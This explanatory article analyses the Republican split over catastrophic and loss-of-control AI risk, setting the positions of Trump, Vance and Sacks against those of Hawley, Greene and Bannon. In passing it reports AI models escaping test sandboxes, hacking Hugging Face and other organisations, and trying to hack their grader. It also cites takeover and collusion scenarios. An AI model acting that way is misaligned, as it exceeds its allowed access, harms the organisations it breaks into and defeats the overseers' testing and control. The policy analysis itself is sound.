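# The Republican Split over Catastrophic AI Risk

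## What do Republicans disagree about, and who is on each side?

Republicans disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, and about what the federal government should do to prevent it. President Donald Trump, Vice President JD Vance and most Republican leaders in Congress have played down the danger, as has David Sacks, the technology investor who was the White House's AI "czar" until 2026. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, the former Georgia congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, take it more seriously and want government to restrain the companies that build AI. A large share of Republican voters also worry about it. For most of 2025 the subject was a minor part of arguments over state laws, chatbots and jobs. It became a separate dispute in the summer and fall of 2026, after two leading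 AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers.

### The risks in dispute

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would count if AI had designed the germ, whether a terrorist or an AI system released it.

Misuse risk is the risk that people, such as terrorists or hostile states, will deliberately use AI to cause harm. The American Conservative's August 2026 essay *How AI Is Splitting the Right* gives the example of a "psychopath" who builds a weapon of mass destruction in a garage with AI's help. The familiar remedies are to limit what the tool will do for strangers, catch the criminal, and keep the technology away from enemies. A conservative can support all of these without believing that a machine will ever act on its own.

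Loss-of-control risk is the catastrophic risk that AI systems will act against human wishes and people will be unable to stop or correct them. The best-known real incident of this type is small. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing two of its models when they escaped a sealed test environment and reached the open internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), the models then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might hold material they needed to complete the test. Nobody had told them to. The incident meets only half of the definition because Hugging Face detected the intrusion, largely with AI tools, so people could still catch systems that acted against their makers' wishes. The fear is of later systems that people could not catch, above all superintelligence, meaning AI that far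 exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work.

The two dangers call for different safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that the risk of someone turning a model into a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. The risk of people losing control of a model, he says, depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what it is doing inside, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A politician who talks only about terrorists and China has therefore not yet taken a position on loss of control.

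### Why "elite against base" is only roughly right

Some members of the Republican elite fear AI too, though they do not control federal AI policy. The split is therefore more complicated than it is often described as being, with a party elite that wants AI and a base that fears it. Hawley is a sitting senator, Greene served in the House, and Bannon worked in the first Trump White House and now reaches activists through the *War Room* podcast. The American Conservative also counts two governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, among the conservatives who are wary of AI.

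Republicans fall into roughly three groups. The first is the administration and the congressional leadership, who decide policy. The second is the accelerationists, the loudest voices around them, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible under few rules. The third is most Republican lawmakers, who are less committed. The American Conservative describes the median Republican lawmaker as apathetic or poorly informed about AI and generally friendly to business, which usually puts that lawmaker on the accelerationists' side by default.

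The populist wing consists of Republican politicians, broadcasters and activists who distrust large technology companies and want government to restrain AI. Its members have audiences and some votes in Congress, but they do not run the agencies or set the legislative calendar.

Republican voters are the third group, and each of the other two says it speaks for them. Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes AI tools for children's internet safety, told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, that the factions opposed to the accelerationists represent "80% plus" of Trump's base. Estes cited no poll and has a stake in the argument. The American Conservative found the survey evidence mixed even on the simpler question of whether conservatives like AI. Some research shows them slightly warmer toward it than liberals, and other surveys show almost no gap between the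 parties. Voters may also have an opinion about AI but give it little weight when they vote, which pollsters call low salience.

### The other quarrels over AI

Most conservative criticism of AI is unrelated to machines escaping control. Populists worry most about jobs. Bannon told Mitchell that Trump was losing support among the youngest adult voters because they fear that AI will take the entry-level office jobs where careers start. Social conservatives, who worry most about children, cite chatbots that flatter or manipulate the young, and lawsuits in which families accuse the chatbot company Character.AI of contributing to their teenagers' suicides.

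Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have angered people who live near them, chiefly over the electricity they use. INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, a Japanese review of the conservative debate, cites polling by the news site Heatmap in which the share of registered voters opposed to a new data center nearby rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later. The polling covers voters of all parties, so it indicates the pressure on Republican candidates but not what Republicans in particular think. Another article in The American Conservative adds censorship and surveillance to the skeptics' concerns.

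Republicans also disagree about state authority. The administration has pursued preemption, a federal rule that would override state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws, and DeSantis and Hawley objected. A governor can object to that purely because they believe states should govern themselves.

A Republican may hold all these complaints and still regard human extinction by AI as science fiction. The remedies also differ. Age limits on chatbots and rules making data centers pay for their own power would not stop a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) from breaking out of a test, and a requirement to test such models before release would not help a laid-off clerk. The concerns overlap somewhat, since mass unemployment and loss of control both require very capable AI, but people who fear one may care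 little about the other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in protest in September 2026, called unemployment "a brief preliminary to deadly superintelligence".

A president can satisfy much of the populist coalition with concessions on child protection and data centers while conceding nothing on loss of control. In November 2025, according to a CNN report that INODS UNVEIL summarizes, Sacks clashed in Vance's office with Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist and Trump ally who accused Sacks of going around Congress to force AI on the country. The order Trump signed the next month partly accommodated Davis's side by exempting child protection and data center rules from its attack on state laws.

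### How conservative outlets divide the camps

Conservative publications divide the sides in different ways. As early as April 2025, UnHerd (2025) described an administration "pulled in three directions", with accelerationists pulling hardest and a populist base suspicious of coastal elites who build "machine gods". Even so, the threat it described from these machine gods was to American workers' jobs.

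Mitchell's article, which the conservative Daily Signal published in January 2026, has four coalitions:

- The tech accelerationists are the strongest on paper, with Sacks, Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as their best-known names.
- The populists want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing. Bannon is a leader.
- The pro-family coalition starts from children, religion and human dignity. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants religious Americans to have a formal voice in White House technology policy.
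- The national security coalition worries that American companies are strengthening China, and it fought the administration over sales of Nvidia's AI chips there.

Some people appear in more than one of these. Hawley opposes the administration on state laws and also wants to cut China off from American AI technology. Estes, the source for much of this classification, describes the populist, pro-family and national security camps as allies against the accelerationists. Estes thought a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could unite everyone except the technology donors. Blackburn said the bill would create a single federal rulebook and protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

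The American Conservative's August essay, by senior editor Luke Nicastro, describes three camps. The skeptics are religious and populist conservatives who see more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development. The techno-optimists, including Sacks and Andreessen, are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the White House. They expect AI to bring cures and fast growth, and they argue that any restraint could let China dominate the century. Nicastro places the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans between these two camps, and cites Senator Ted Cruz of Texas as someone who reached the middle position by thinking the issue through. This camp leans toward the optimists but makes concessions that give up little where voters are angry.

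Nicastro's scheme explains more about power than Mitchell's because it includes the undecided lawmakers whose votes would settle any bill. Nicastro also acknowledged that some disputes cut across the camps. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favor selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, think tanks otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it. Nicastro thought the optimists were more likely to win because they had the money, the momentum and the policy apparatus, while the Skeptics had no coherent alternative. City Journal looks beyond policy to an older quarrel between "post-liberals", who want a more communitarian and virtuous order, and libertarian futurists who sometimes treat innovation as enough to sustain a civilization.

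None of these writers uses loss of control as the dividing line. Nicastro's essay came out a month after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face and does not mention it. The closest the essay comes to the subject of losing control is a remark by Brad Littlejohn, an adviser to a socially conservative AI policy group, that even the technology's builders "can't tell us where this is going". Littlejohn then turned immediately to the harm to children, workers and communities. So as late as August 2026, a well-informed conservative could describe the whole Republican fight over AI and barely mention that humans might lose control of it.

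### What brought the issue to a head

That became much harder within three weeks. In July, OpenAI had admitted that its models were the source of an attack on Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic made a similar admission nine days later. *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that three Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and entered real organizations' systems. These disclosures are stronger evidence than any forecast because both companies were admitting to embarrassing failures, and Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI named its own models as the source. Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

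On September 8 Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Researchers had quit with such warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were more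 concerned.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more such posts. In one, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know the odds of literal extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

The posts are good evidence of what the builders believe but weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified loss of control. The narrower event got the higher estimate, which suggests that these estimates are unreliable. Trent (2026) also raises the suspicion of self-interest in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, which calls existential risk Anthropic's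 marketing department. But Drake Thomas of Anthropic offered to burn his own shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival, according to a CNN report relayed in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on September 12. In it, he asked the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, without stopping. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) traces his change of mind to two developments: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of such agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators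 "employee-like access" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk also responded favorably.

Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should police itself. The essay raised a more awkward problem for Republicans, because the accelerationists had tended to treat the interests of the biggest AI companies as America's own, and now the heads of those companies were asking to go slower.

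The main events run as follows.

- **February 2025:** Vance tells an AI summit in Paris that he has come to talk about opportunity, not safety.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.
- **November 2025:** Sacks and Davis clash over preemption in Vance's office.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs an order asking companies to share new AI models with the government for evaluation before wide release.
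- **July 21, 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models hacked Hugging Face.
- **July 30, 2026:** Anthropic discloses break-ins by three Claude models.
- **September 8, 2026:** Coxon resigns, and current Anthropic staff back the warning.
- **September 12, 2026:** Amodei calls on the industry to "pace the frontier".
- **September 14, 2026:** Trump calls the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax".
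- **October 4, 2026:** Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, has quit over a "broken" culture.
- **November 3, 2026:** Republicans lose the midterm elections.
- **November 2026:** Amodei publishes a second essay, with proposed principles for AI legislation.
- **December 2026:** The Congress elected in 2024 enters its last weeks.

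## Why do Vance, Sacks and Trump play down the danger?

Trump and Vance both rejected Amodei's request for a slower pace on September 14, 2026, two days after he made it, but they gave different reasons. Trump wrote that the danger was a hoax. Vance said he was concerned about AI's development but distrusted the companies asking for rules. Sacks had written a year earlier that the technology's progress had already proved the pessimists wrong.

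A politician who plays down loss-of-control risk may be making any of four claims:

- The danger is unreal.
- The danger is real but distant.
- The danger is real, but losing to China would be worse.
- The danger is real, but regulation is the wrong remedy.

Evidence about how AI systems behave can weaken the claims that the danger is unreal or distant. It has much less effect on leaders who already accept that the danger is real and object only to regulation. They might agree to some other safeguard, whereas leaders who think the danger is a hoax have no reason to look for one.

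### What has Vance said?

Vance set out the administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, the administration would avoid "excessive regulation", AI would stay free of ideological bias, and workers would share in the gains. He compared the moment to the invention of the steam engine and said that overregulation could stop the new industrial revolution from happening. His best-known line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," came in a passage about energy. He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

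Near the end of the speech, Vance made one concession, saying that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", "but focus matters". Just before that, he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and applied the same thought to AI. The comparison fits misuse risk well, and Vance promised in the same speech to keep American AI away from hostile regimes, but it does not cover loss of control, because a sword never acts on its own. Vance did not discuss the possibility of an AI system defying its owners anywhere in the speech.

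Vance had to discuss one three months later, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome. Douthat's previous guest, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, improve very quickly and escape human control. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*.

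Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be "getting out of control in some way". According to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Vance replied that he did not know, and he did not call the scenario absurd. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

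In the same interview, he was optimistic about jobs. He said cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and he expected AI to make truck drivers safer and better paid. But he feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to people, and that the country might soon wake up "in a world where there is no cybersecurity". He also said the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

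By September 2026, Vance was talking about AI far more often, but his message was not always consistent. Early in the month he said on a podcast that he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around it (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). Two weeks later he told Americans that they "should not be scared" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He also told AI companies not to build a "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation (Times of Oman, 2026, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*).

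Vance's Frankenstein metaphor largely fits the fear of losing control of AI, since the creature in Mary Shelley's novel escapes its maker and kills people. But Vance used it to blame the makers. The Christian broadcaster's report *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (CBN News, 2026) put his remark beside news of an AI system behaving like the creature, so its audience could easily have thought he was warning about the machines.

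Vance ruled out that interpretation at the end of the month. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reported that he dismissed the idea of AI seizing nuclear weapons and unleashing killer robots, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. He added that frontier models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. In early October he compared the excitement over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to COVID-19, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

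Vance's suspicion of the companies' motives goes back to Paris, where he said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whom the rules would benefit. In September 2026 he told reporters that having so many leading companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not explain what they hoped to gain. Sacks had offered an explanation in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. On this theory, a large company can afford legal and testing costs that would put a start-up out of business, so it profits from rules that bind both. Trump contradicted this theory when he wrote that the regulation AI leaders wanted would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A company's self-interest is a good reason to read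 its draft law closely, but it is not evidence about whether the company's models can escape.

Vance's view of AI's economic effects has changed. In Paris he said AI "will never replace human beings". Around the start of December 2026, he warned at Samford University in Alabama that it could produce extreme wealth inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves, according to *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, which compares coverage by different outlets, also lists inequality and AI among his subjects.

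On loss of control, Vance has changed only his tone. His cybersecurity warning of September 2026 repeated what he had told Douthat sixteen months earlier, and his answer about China was much the same. He was arguably more open to the danger in 2025, when he left the question of a pause unresolved, than in 2026, when he dismissed Skynet. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls his position a "half-skeptical act". Some of it may be performance, but Vance voiced his fears about chatbots and hacking well before they were useful to a candidate.

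### What is Sacks's case?

Sacks ran AI policy from the White House as its AI czar until March 2026, when he became a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that advises the president but cannot make rules. He also has a large audience through *All-In*, the technology and politics podcast he co-hosts.

Sacks made the most technical argument of the three men in a long post on X in August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. He disputed the theory of a fast takeoff, in which the company with the best model uses it to build a better one, which builds a better one still, until a single system is so far ahead that nobody can compete with it or restrain it. Sacks wrote that the opposite was happening. The leading models scored about the same on standard tests, and companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them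 has taken off. Models were also developing different strengths, so no single one was becoming all-knowing.

He therefore expected hard competition among five American companies to produce a balance of power among people using rival AI systems, with no single machine ruling everyone. He thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of government and big companies that used "trust and safety" as a cover for censorship. By his reasoning, safety rules that concentrated AI in a few approved hands would help bring about the outcome he feared most. He added that models could not set their own objectives and needed constant human prompting and checking.

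But Sacks wrote that the race was changing quickly and that the market might still shrink to a few companies.

### What reasons did Trump give?

Trump had rejected the calls for a slowdown even before his posts of September 14. The day before, he told reporters in Ireland that whoever won in AI would win overall, and that unnamed "negative forces" were promoting fears of things that would never happen, according to ifeng's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on *The Washington Post*.

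Trump made his longest argument the next day in a Truth Social post, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) links to. He called AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would ruin them, and likened the fear to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He said China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He also complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. He predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet had.

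None of this concerns what AI systems can do. The remarks about China, Finland and growth are reasons to build quickly, and Trump could have made them while accepting that the danger was real. The comparison with his impeachments is about who is spreading the warning. It would not persuade anyone who had heard the warning from Musk, a prominent figure on Trump's side who had endorsed Amodei's essay.

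In another post that day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that he called himself the "Hoax Buster" and mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel", while some of his senior officials were open to regulation.

The three men hold different combinations of the four claims.

| Claim | Trump | Sacks | Vance |
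|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is unreal | Yes, it is a "hoax" | Partly: he says events disproved the fast-takeoff theory | Only in its "Skynet" form |
| It is real but distant | No | Closest to his view, since he allows that things could change | He has not argued this |
| Losing to China would be worse | Yes, as a reason for speed | Yes, as a reason to welcome competition | Yes, and it is why he doubts a pause |
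| Regulation is the wrong remedy | Yes, a strong president is enough | Yes, it centralizes power | Partly: he wants to "regulate smartly" |

### Is the danger unreal?

The July disclosures count most heavily against Trump, because OpenAI itself admitted that its models had acted against its wishes. But they do not show that AI will destroy humanity. A defender of Trump could fairly point out that Hugging Face caught the intrusion, and that a break-in at a software company is far less serious than extinction.

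That argument supports thinking the risk is small, but Trump did not make it. Calling the danger a "hoax" implies that somebody invented it, which is implausible because so many people who believe in it have little to gain. Coxon, for example, gave up a job at Anthropic to warn about it.

Vance's narrower denial separates a robot takeover, which he treats as fantasy, from hacking by frontier models, which he treats as a serious concern. But the July hacking was itself a small loss of control, and Amodei's warning was about swarms of agents taking over much of the internet, not about robots. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal connected hacking with loss of control in a letter quoted by Solender, writing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about whether agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". Even if Vance rejects the film's plot, he still has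 to explain what would stop a more capable model from doing what OpenAI's did in July.

### Is the danger real but distant?

Sacks's verdict on the fast takeoff came too early. *AI 2027* placed its takeoff in 2027, so nothing that happened by August 2025 could have refuted it. Sacks did have some support from Kokotajlo, who said in late 2025 that progress was somewhat behind the scenario and that he now thought of a date around 2030. But by the summer of 2026 AI systems had begun to help build their successors, the first step in the process that Sacks said was not happening.

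He was right that several companies would stay competitive. More than a year after his post, no American developer has a clear lead over all the others. But close competition is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. If every company uses AI to improve its AI, they can all speed up together and still get similar test scores.

It is also unclear whether rival models keep one another in check. Hugging Face's use of AI to detect the July attack supports Sacks's view, since it set one company's AI against another's. But competition had not kept OpenAI's or Anthropic's models contained, and each additional company at the frontier adds another place from which a model might escape. Rivalry also puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage, which is why Amodei addressed his appeal to the whole industry.

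Sacks's remark about objectives was half right. People gave OpenAI's models their goal in July, but the models chose the break-in as a way to reach it. A machine that pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means, and that people could not stop, would be out of control even if it never invented a goal of its own.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, offers a more general reply. Speaking to the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that intelligence sometimes has thresholds, and that crossing one in human evolution brought abilities that earlier species lacked. Nobody knows where such thresholds lie for machines, or whether there are any, so Soares said the decisive change could come "this year" or take ten. His argument weakens confident claims that the danger is far off and makes a steady record of harmless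 progress less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the danger is near.

### Would losing to China be worse?

The argument about China is the most serious of the four because it can persuade even someone who fears AI. If the United States stopped and China continued, Americans would face whatever dangers Chinese AI brought and have less power to address them. A pause that nobody can verify would reward the side that cheated. Vance's "I don't know" was a reasonable answer to Douthat's question.

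The usual reply is that this argument assumes a superintelligence can be controlled, which is the point in dispute. Vance fears that Americans will live under an AI that China controls. But if no one can control a superintelligence, neither government wins by building it first, and hurrying only makes both lose sooner. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario about this choice, American officials press on because China is months behind, and the American and Chinese systems strike a bargain at the expense of the people who built them. The scenario is fiction and does not show how likely this outcome is, but Vance had read it, and his answer to Douthat did not address its central point.

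The China argument is a strong objection to a one-sided halt but a weak one to testing. A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to check its models, and a model that breaks out of its test environment would not help it compete. According to ifeng, Amodei asked for independent oversight of how companies develop models, regulation of the whole industry and an international agreement. The agreement is meant to meet Vance's objection, but whether it could do so depends on each side being able to verify what the other was doing. This is a hard technical problem that Vance has not discussed in any detail.

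Trump's account of Xi omits two agreements that China has made about AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement issued by the first AI safety summit in 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control" in advanced AI. In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such agreements are easy to make, and neither slowed Chinese development, but they suggest that Beijing recognizes the danger, which is the minimum that any bargain would need.

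The administration has not always acted as if losing to China were the worst outcome, either. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which are powerful enough to train advanced models, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. Sacks has defended chip exports by arguing that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Selling the chips may be sound strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with telling Americans that the race is too close to allow time for safety tests.

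Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the underlying difficulty as a "trilemma" in the council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but these goals conflict in some respects. In his September remarks, Vance tried to do all three at once.

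### Is regulation the wrong remedy?

Vance and Sacks have a traditional conservative argument against regulation that does not depend on any view about AI. Vance said in Paris that European privacy law had burdened small companies with endless compliance costs and had led some to block European users altogether. Sacks fears that officials with power over AI would use it to control what people can say. Rules written in a panic can also remain after it ends, which is probably what Vance wanted his audience to remember about COVID-19.

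The comparison to Covid is awkward for Trump because the virus was real, and Americans mostly disagreed about whether lockdowns and mandates did more good than harm. A Republican who thinks of AI that way has accepted that there is a danger to respond to.

Legislators can also address some of the objection by drafting laws carefully. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would not face the costs that worried Vance. Requiring developers to report escapes, or to let outsiders test a model before release, would not let officials decide what a chatbot may tell its users. Sacks's fear of centralized power applies more strongly to a licensing system, in which the government would decide who may build a frontier model.

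Vance has not ruled out accepting such rules. He told reporters that Congress and the White House should agree on an approach, and his objections in September were about the companies' motives and the risk of falling behind China. He has not yet named a safeguard against loss of control that he would support.

Trump's alternative is to rely on the president's judgment. A president can respond to an emergency faster than Congress can, but only if someone tells him about it. In July, the first warning came from the company that OpenAI's models had attacked.

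## What do Hawley, Greene and Bannon fear, and what do they want?

Hawley, Greene and Bannon agree more about whom to blame than about what might go wrong. All three think a few technology companies are gaining too much power, and all three opposed Trump's attempts to stop states from regulating them. Their warnings have mostly concerned jobs, children, water supplies and self-government. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, loss of control over AI appeared in a bill Hawley had sponsored and a statement Bannon had signed, but the three said little about it in their best-known speeches and interviews.

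### Hawley: workers and children first, rogue agents later

Hawley made his first long case against the AI industry on September 4, 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference, an annual meeting of the nationalist right in Washington. *The right's looming war over AI*, in the evangelical magazine WORLD, contrasted this with another event that day, where Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Trump.

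Hawley attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. Hawley's office, in *ICYMI* (2025), presented it as an ideology that would concentrate power in a small elite. Hawley argued that farmers and construction workers live by their bodies and labor, so a movement that wants to leave the body behind has no place for them. He quoted the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and took the words "a few of us" as a sign of the movement's elitism.

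The rest of the speech was about power and work. Hawley cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within five years, and said self-driving vehicles would put America's 3.5 million truckers out of work. The worst future he described was a "caste system" in which genetically modified people used AI to rule everyone else. This is nearly the opposite of loss of control, because the AI's owners would still control it.

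Most of his proposals followed from those fears. He wanted to let only humans drive, sign contracts or advise on critical medical treatment, to let people sue companies that used their data, and to make employers report each worker they replaced with a machine. He also wanted strict standards for chatbots that talk to children. He went further in proposing that "the government should inspect all of these frontier AI systems". An inspector might well discover that a model was deceiving its makers or could break out of a test. But Hawley's stated reason was to learn what the "tech titans" planned to build, so he wanted inspections as a way to watch the owners.

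Hawley kept to these subjects for most of the following year. In January, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described him as a possible presidential candidate who was betting that children's safety, job fears and rising costs could turn his party against the technology companies. In February, an interviewer from the political magazine Compact asked him to name the greatest risks of AI. Hawley said the people in the room knew far more than he did about the technical and national security risks, and put the replacement of workers at the top of his own list. He argued that people who cannot earn a living depend on others, and that a republic needs independent citizens.

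Hawley turned this into a challenge to his party on June 2, 2026, hours after Trump signed the order asking companies to submit new models for review. He spoke at a gala for American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vance. About 500 people attended, including senior members of Vance's staff, according to a Dispatch article excerpted by American Compass. The Dispatch's reporter thought Hawley took care not to criticize Trump but implicitly condemned Vance for his position on AI and his friendships with Silicon Valley investors.

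Hawley told the American Compass gala that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant", according to his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). The expanded version in First Things, *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, replaced "the boardroom" with "the donor class and the share price". The covenant is the promise that Puritan settlers made aboard the *Arbella* in 1630 to live in freedom under God's laws. Hawley takes it to mean that Americans have always shaped their economy to protect workers, families and the poor. His examples include the Homestead Act, which gave public land to settlers who would work it, and the eight-hour day. He then applied the principle to jobs, data centers and children.

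Hawley called AI a tool whose effects depended on "whose hands will hold it". He then wrote that AI, "left to itself", would choose "the appetite" over moral liberty. This could be mistaken for a warning about machines with a will of their own, but he went on to say that AI would gather power into fewer hands. Vance had used Lafayette's sword in Paris to make the same point, that AI does what its holder wants. He and Hawley draw opposite conclusions about regulation.

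The same is true of the op-ed that Hawley published in The Free Press a week later. Although his office posted it under the headline "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It", its section on safety is about children. In *Hawley Op-Ed* (2026), he argued that the most dangerous place for AI is "your child's bedroom", and his evidence was the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT coached him toward suicide. Hawley ended with a warning from C. S. Lewis that the conquest of nature turns into "the conquest of some men by other men". He called that, and not job loss, "the final stake". Later that month he also attacked the AI companies at the Teamsters union's convention, as Axios reported in *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

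By then his legislation already went further than his speeches. He and Blumenthal had sponsored a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for several dangers, including loss of control. After the July disclosures and the warnings from Anthropic's staff, Hawley began to speak about the subject directly. His Senate subcommittee opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack, and he wrote to Altman that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At a hearing on September 30 he proposed to hold companies liable when their agents attack a hospital or a bank. He called the agents "a product" and said their makers should answer for them if they had been reckless, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

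Hawley has therefore moved further on loss of control than Vance has, though he takes much the same approach as he did with chatbots, which is that the law should make companies pay when they harm people. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, and it suits a break-in like the one in July. It is a weaker answer to the catastrophe his letter mentioned, because a company could not pay for damage on that scale and there might be no survivors to sue it.

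### Greene: nobody knows what AI will do

Greene came to the subject by accident, after voting in May 2025 for Trump's budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. She then found out that the bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. In a June post on X quoted by the Washington Examiner, she said she would have voted no had she known. She argued that the ban violated states' rights and that, because people had "no idea what AI will be capable of in the next 10 years", tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous".

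Greene's second reason does not depend on any prediction about AI. If nobody knows what a technology will do, a legislature should keep its power to respond, whether the trouble turns out to be unemployment, fraud or a system that people cannot stop. Greene did not single out the last of these, loss of control. Her argument is strongest against people who are sure the danger is imaginary or far off, as Sacks nearly was two months later. It offers much less guidance on how a state should use the power it keeps.

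At a House hearing she chaired on June 5, she said she supported AI "in many different faculties", according to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology.

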